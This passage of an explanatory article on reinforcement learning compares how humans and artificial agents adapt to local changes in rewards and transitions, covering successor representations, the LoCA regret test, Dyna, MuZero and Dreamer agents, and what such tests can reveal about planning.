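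The 58 participants adjusted their preferences most after a change in rewards, less after a change in transitions, and least when nothing had changed. A learner using cached values would not adjust to either change, a planner would adjust equally to both, and a learner using a successor representation would adjust only to the change in rewards. The results fit a mixture of planning and a successor representation.

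The researchers ran a second experiment with 88 people to test whether people simply learn new transitions less well than new rewards. They added a third kind of change, in which only a reward changed but a different action became best at the middle stage. A successor representation fails here because it has stored where the old choice at that stage would lead. People adapted about as poorly as they did to changed transitions, although they had no new transitions to learn.

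This third change also distinguishes a goal-conditioned agent from one whose predictions are tied to a single policy, though the two give the same answers in the three rooms. The goal-conditioned agent would pass if given the newly valuable end state as its goal, because its values for that goal already assume the best action at every stage. People have difficulty with this change, which suggests that they rely on predictions tied to one policy rather than on a separate policy for each goal.

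### Building up to planning from temporal-difference learning

Russek and colleagues asked how much of this flexibility could come from *temporal-difference learning*, in which each prediction moves towards the reward just received plus the next prediction. Q-learning is one example. The question matters in neuroscience because the activity of dopamine neurons resembles the error in such predictions, yet dopamine also seems to affect behaviour that looks model-based. Russek and colleagues simulated agents in mazes based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments.

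Their first agent learns a successor representation by temporal differences. It explores a maze at random, and then the experimenter puts it on one square several times and rewards it there. From the starting square, it immediately takes the shortest path to the reward. An agent with cached values does not do this, even with one step of lookahead.

Then a barrier blocks the agent's usual route. The agent discovers the barrier only from the square next to it, so it corrects its predictions for that square alone. Its predictions for squares nearer the start are still based on the open route, so when it returns to the start, it walks towards the barrier instead of taking the detour. More practice beside the barrier wouldn't help, and Russek and colleagues stress that no setting of the learning rate or any other parameter removes failures like this.

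The second agent stores one-step transition probabilities and recalculates its successor representation before each decision. After "left" and "right" swap in the three rooms, it calculates that it would never reach the Lab by always going left, so "left" is worth 0. Going right once and left from then on is worth 0.3. The agent therefore goes right and passes the test, but it undervalues "right" (the true value is 0.522) because it assumes it will follow the old policy afterwards.

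In the third approach, the agent replays stored experience between decisions to correct its successor representation. Russek and colleagues conclude that their family of algorithms can account for the full range of apparently model-based behaviour in animals while keeping temporal-difference learning at its core. But both agents that can handle a blocked path store information about single steps, either as probabilities or as remembered transitions. The results therefore show that the learning rule can be model-free, but not that an agent can do without this information.

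### Local changes for machines

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced similar tests for artificial agents in *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for local change adaptation). The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first, the reward is 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2. With a discount factor of 0.97, an agent should head for T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. After training, the reward at T1 falls to 1, so the agent should head for T2 from almost everywhere.

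The agent experiences the change only close to T1, in an area it can't leave without ending the episode. It then trains in the whole environment again. The *LoCA regret* is the number of training steps it needs to reach T2 reliably, each weighted by the share of test episodes that fail. An ideal planner scores 0, because it can work out the new policy before it leaves the area around T1.

In a small grid, the results in thousands of steps were:

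| Agent | Regret when learning from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7.3 | 0 |
| Planner with irrelevant detail in its states | 33.0 | 0 |
| Sarsa, a model-free relative of Q-learning | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |

Judged by how fast they learn a single task, Sarsa and the planner with the poor representation look alike. The LoCA regret separates them.

Van Seijen and colleagues also compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead, all with the same limited planning, and found LoCA regrets of 1.7, 24.9 and 34.8. Unlike the one-step model, the longer ones predict what happens if the agent takes one action and then continues as usual. If the agent is two steps from T2, such a model predicts that after one step towards T2 the agent will turn round and head for T1, as it always has. The information that T2 is now the better destination therefore hardly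 spreads to other states. Gamma-models should have the same weakness, unless the agent retrains them on old data.

MuZero, which plans with a learned model before every move, was given the test in a version of MountainCar. Its regret was 2.2 at the best setting, compared with 7.3 for Sarsa, a model-free agent. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but slower than an ideal planner, which would adapt immediately.

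### Why agents with models fail

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) argues that a regret above 0 is weak evidence about planning, because better exploration or a better representation can also speed up relearning. On this view, MuZero's advantage over Sarsa isn't good evidence that MuZero used its model to adapt. In the paper's stricter version of the test, an agent passes only if it finds a nearly optimal policy for the whole environment while its experience is still confined to the area around T1.

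They first tried three tabular agents with learned models in a grid where a quarter of moves go in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one passed. It used a one-step model to update the values of randomly chosen states. The second had the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state, so its values didn't change outside the area around T1. The third predicted two steps ahead and had the policy problem described above. Sarsa also failed, but it earned more than the two failing planners because it kept going to T1 for a reward of 1, while they mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing.

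The researchers then ran the test with a simulated two-joint arm on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn neural-network models from camera images. Both failed, whether or not the replay buffer was cleared when the reward changed. With the old data still in the buffer, DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at T1. With the buffer cleared, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else, including at T2. This problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, is common when networks train only on new data.

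Wan and colleagues avoided this dilemma with a version of Dyna that uses a linear model. Each of the model's features covers only a small region, so learning about T1 barely affects predictions elsewhere. This agent passed the test in MountainCar, even when moves were partly random, but a neural-network version did not. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a buffer that forgets only locally, which in principle removes the outdated rewards near T1 and keeps the data that stops the network from forgetting the rest.

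Both LoCA studies changed only the reward, which is the easier of the two changes in the three rooms. But the agents had a harder task than the ones in the table, because they had to notice the change themselves and correct their models. Their failures are therefore better evidence about how neural networks update their knowledge than about whether the agents had useful models before the change.

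An agent also wouldn't need a one-step model to pass. Suppose a goal-conditioned agent has separate values for reaching T1 and T2, and stores the reward at each as a single number. When the reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1, the agent updates that number, multiplies each goal's value by its reward, and picks the goal with the larger product. This works because reaching either state ends the episode, so the agent never has to combine the two goals. But it would have to avoid forgetting its goal values while it trains near T1.

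### Newer world-model agents

Two recent studies used DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, and changed the environment's dynamics. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) abruptly altered parts of a simulation after training. The model's predictions closely matched the measurements before the change and diverged from them afterwards. When the change affected only part of a robot arm, the predictions for other parts stayed accurate. A one-step model can therefore reveal that something has changed, and roughly where, but this experiment didn't test whether the agent could adapt.

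*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tested adaptation on a physical model car. The agent needed about 10,000 further steps to adjust to an isolated change in the car's dynamics, and about 40,000 to adjust from the simulator to the physical car. This is practical for a robot, but the agent has to relearn from new experience, whereas the planner in the three rooms adapts without any.

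For goal-conditioned agents, the closest recent test is probably ForkWorld, where "up" and "down" sometimes swap. But the agents had trained on both versions, so those with memory only had to recognise which one they were in. In this way they resemble Akam and colleagues' agent that tracks which state gives more reward. Their success doesn't show that they could cope with a change they hadn't seen before.

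### What a pass or a failure can establish

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that sorting behaviour into two categories can mislead researchers in both directions. Model-free learning can look like planning if the agent has a suitable memory or representation of the state. A planner can look model-free because, to pass a devaluation test, it has to update its goal, search its model for a path and act on the plan, and a fault at any of these stages produces what looks like a habit. They add that some learners use a model without planning, for instance to work out the reward an unchosen option would have given, and then make an ordinary model-free update.

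Machine experiments show clearly that an agent can have a model and still fail these tests, because researchers know how the agents work. Wan and colleagues' second grid agent had a one-step model but failed because it never used the model to update distant states. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from the LoCA results that learning a model and planning with it do not guarantee that an agent can revise outdated predictions while keeping those that still hold. It also calls the reward-change test narrow, and passing it would not show that an agent has this wider ability.

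Passing a test is more informative, but how much it shows depends on what changed. Adapting to a new reward rules out little more than cached values for a single goal. If the agent also adapts to a new transition, at a distance and without retracing the route, that rules out a fixed successor representation and an ordinary goal-conditioned value function too. The main remaining alternative to model-based planning is that training had already covered the change.

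An experimenter could test for that by leaving some changes out of training. In the parcel example, the agent could first watch the door with no parcel to deliver, then choose between one try at the door and a courier with a 50% chance of arriving on time. Training would include only some opening probabilities, and the test would use others, both above and below 0.5. To choose well, the agent would have to infer something like the door's opening probability from what it saw and use it to decide. The experimenter still couldn't tell from the choices alone whether the agent searched through possible futures or had learned a rule that maps observed openings directly to actions.
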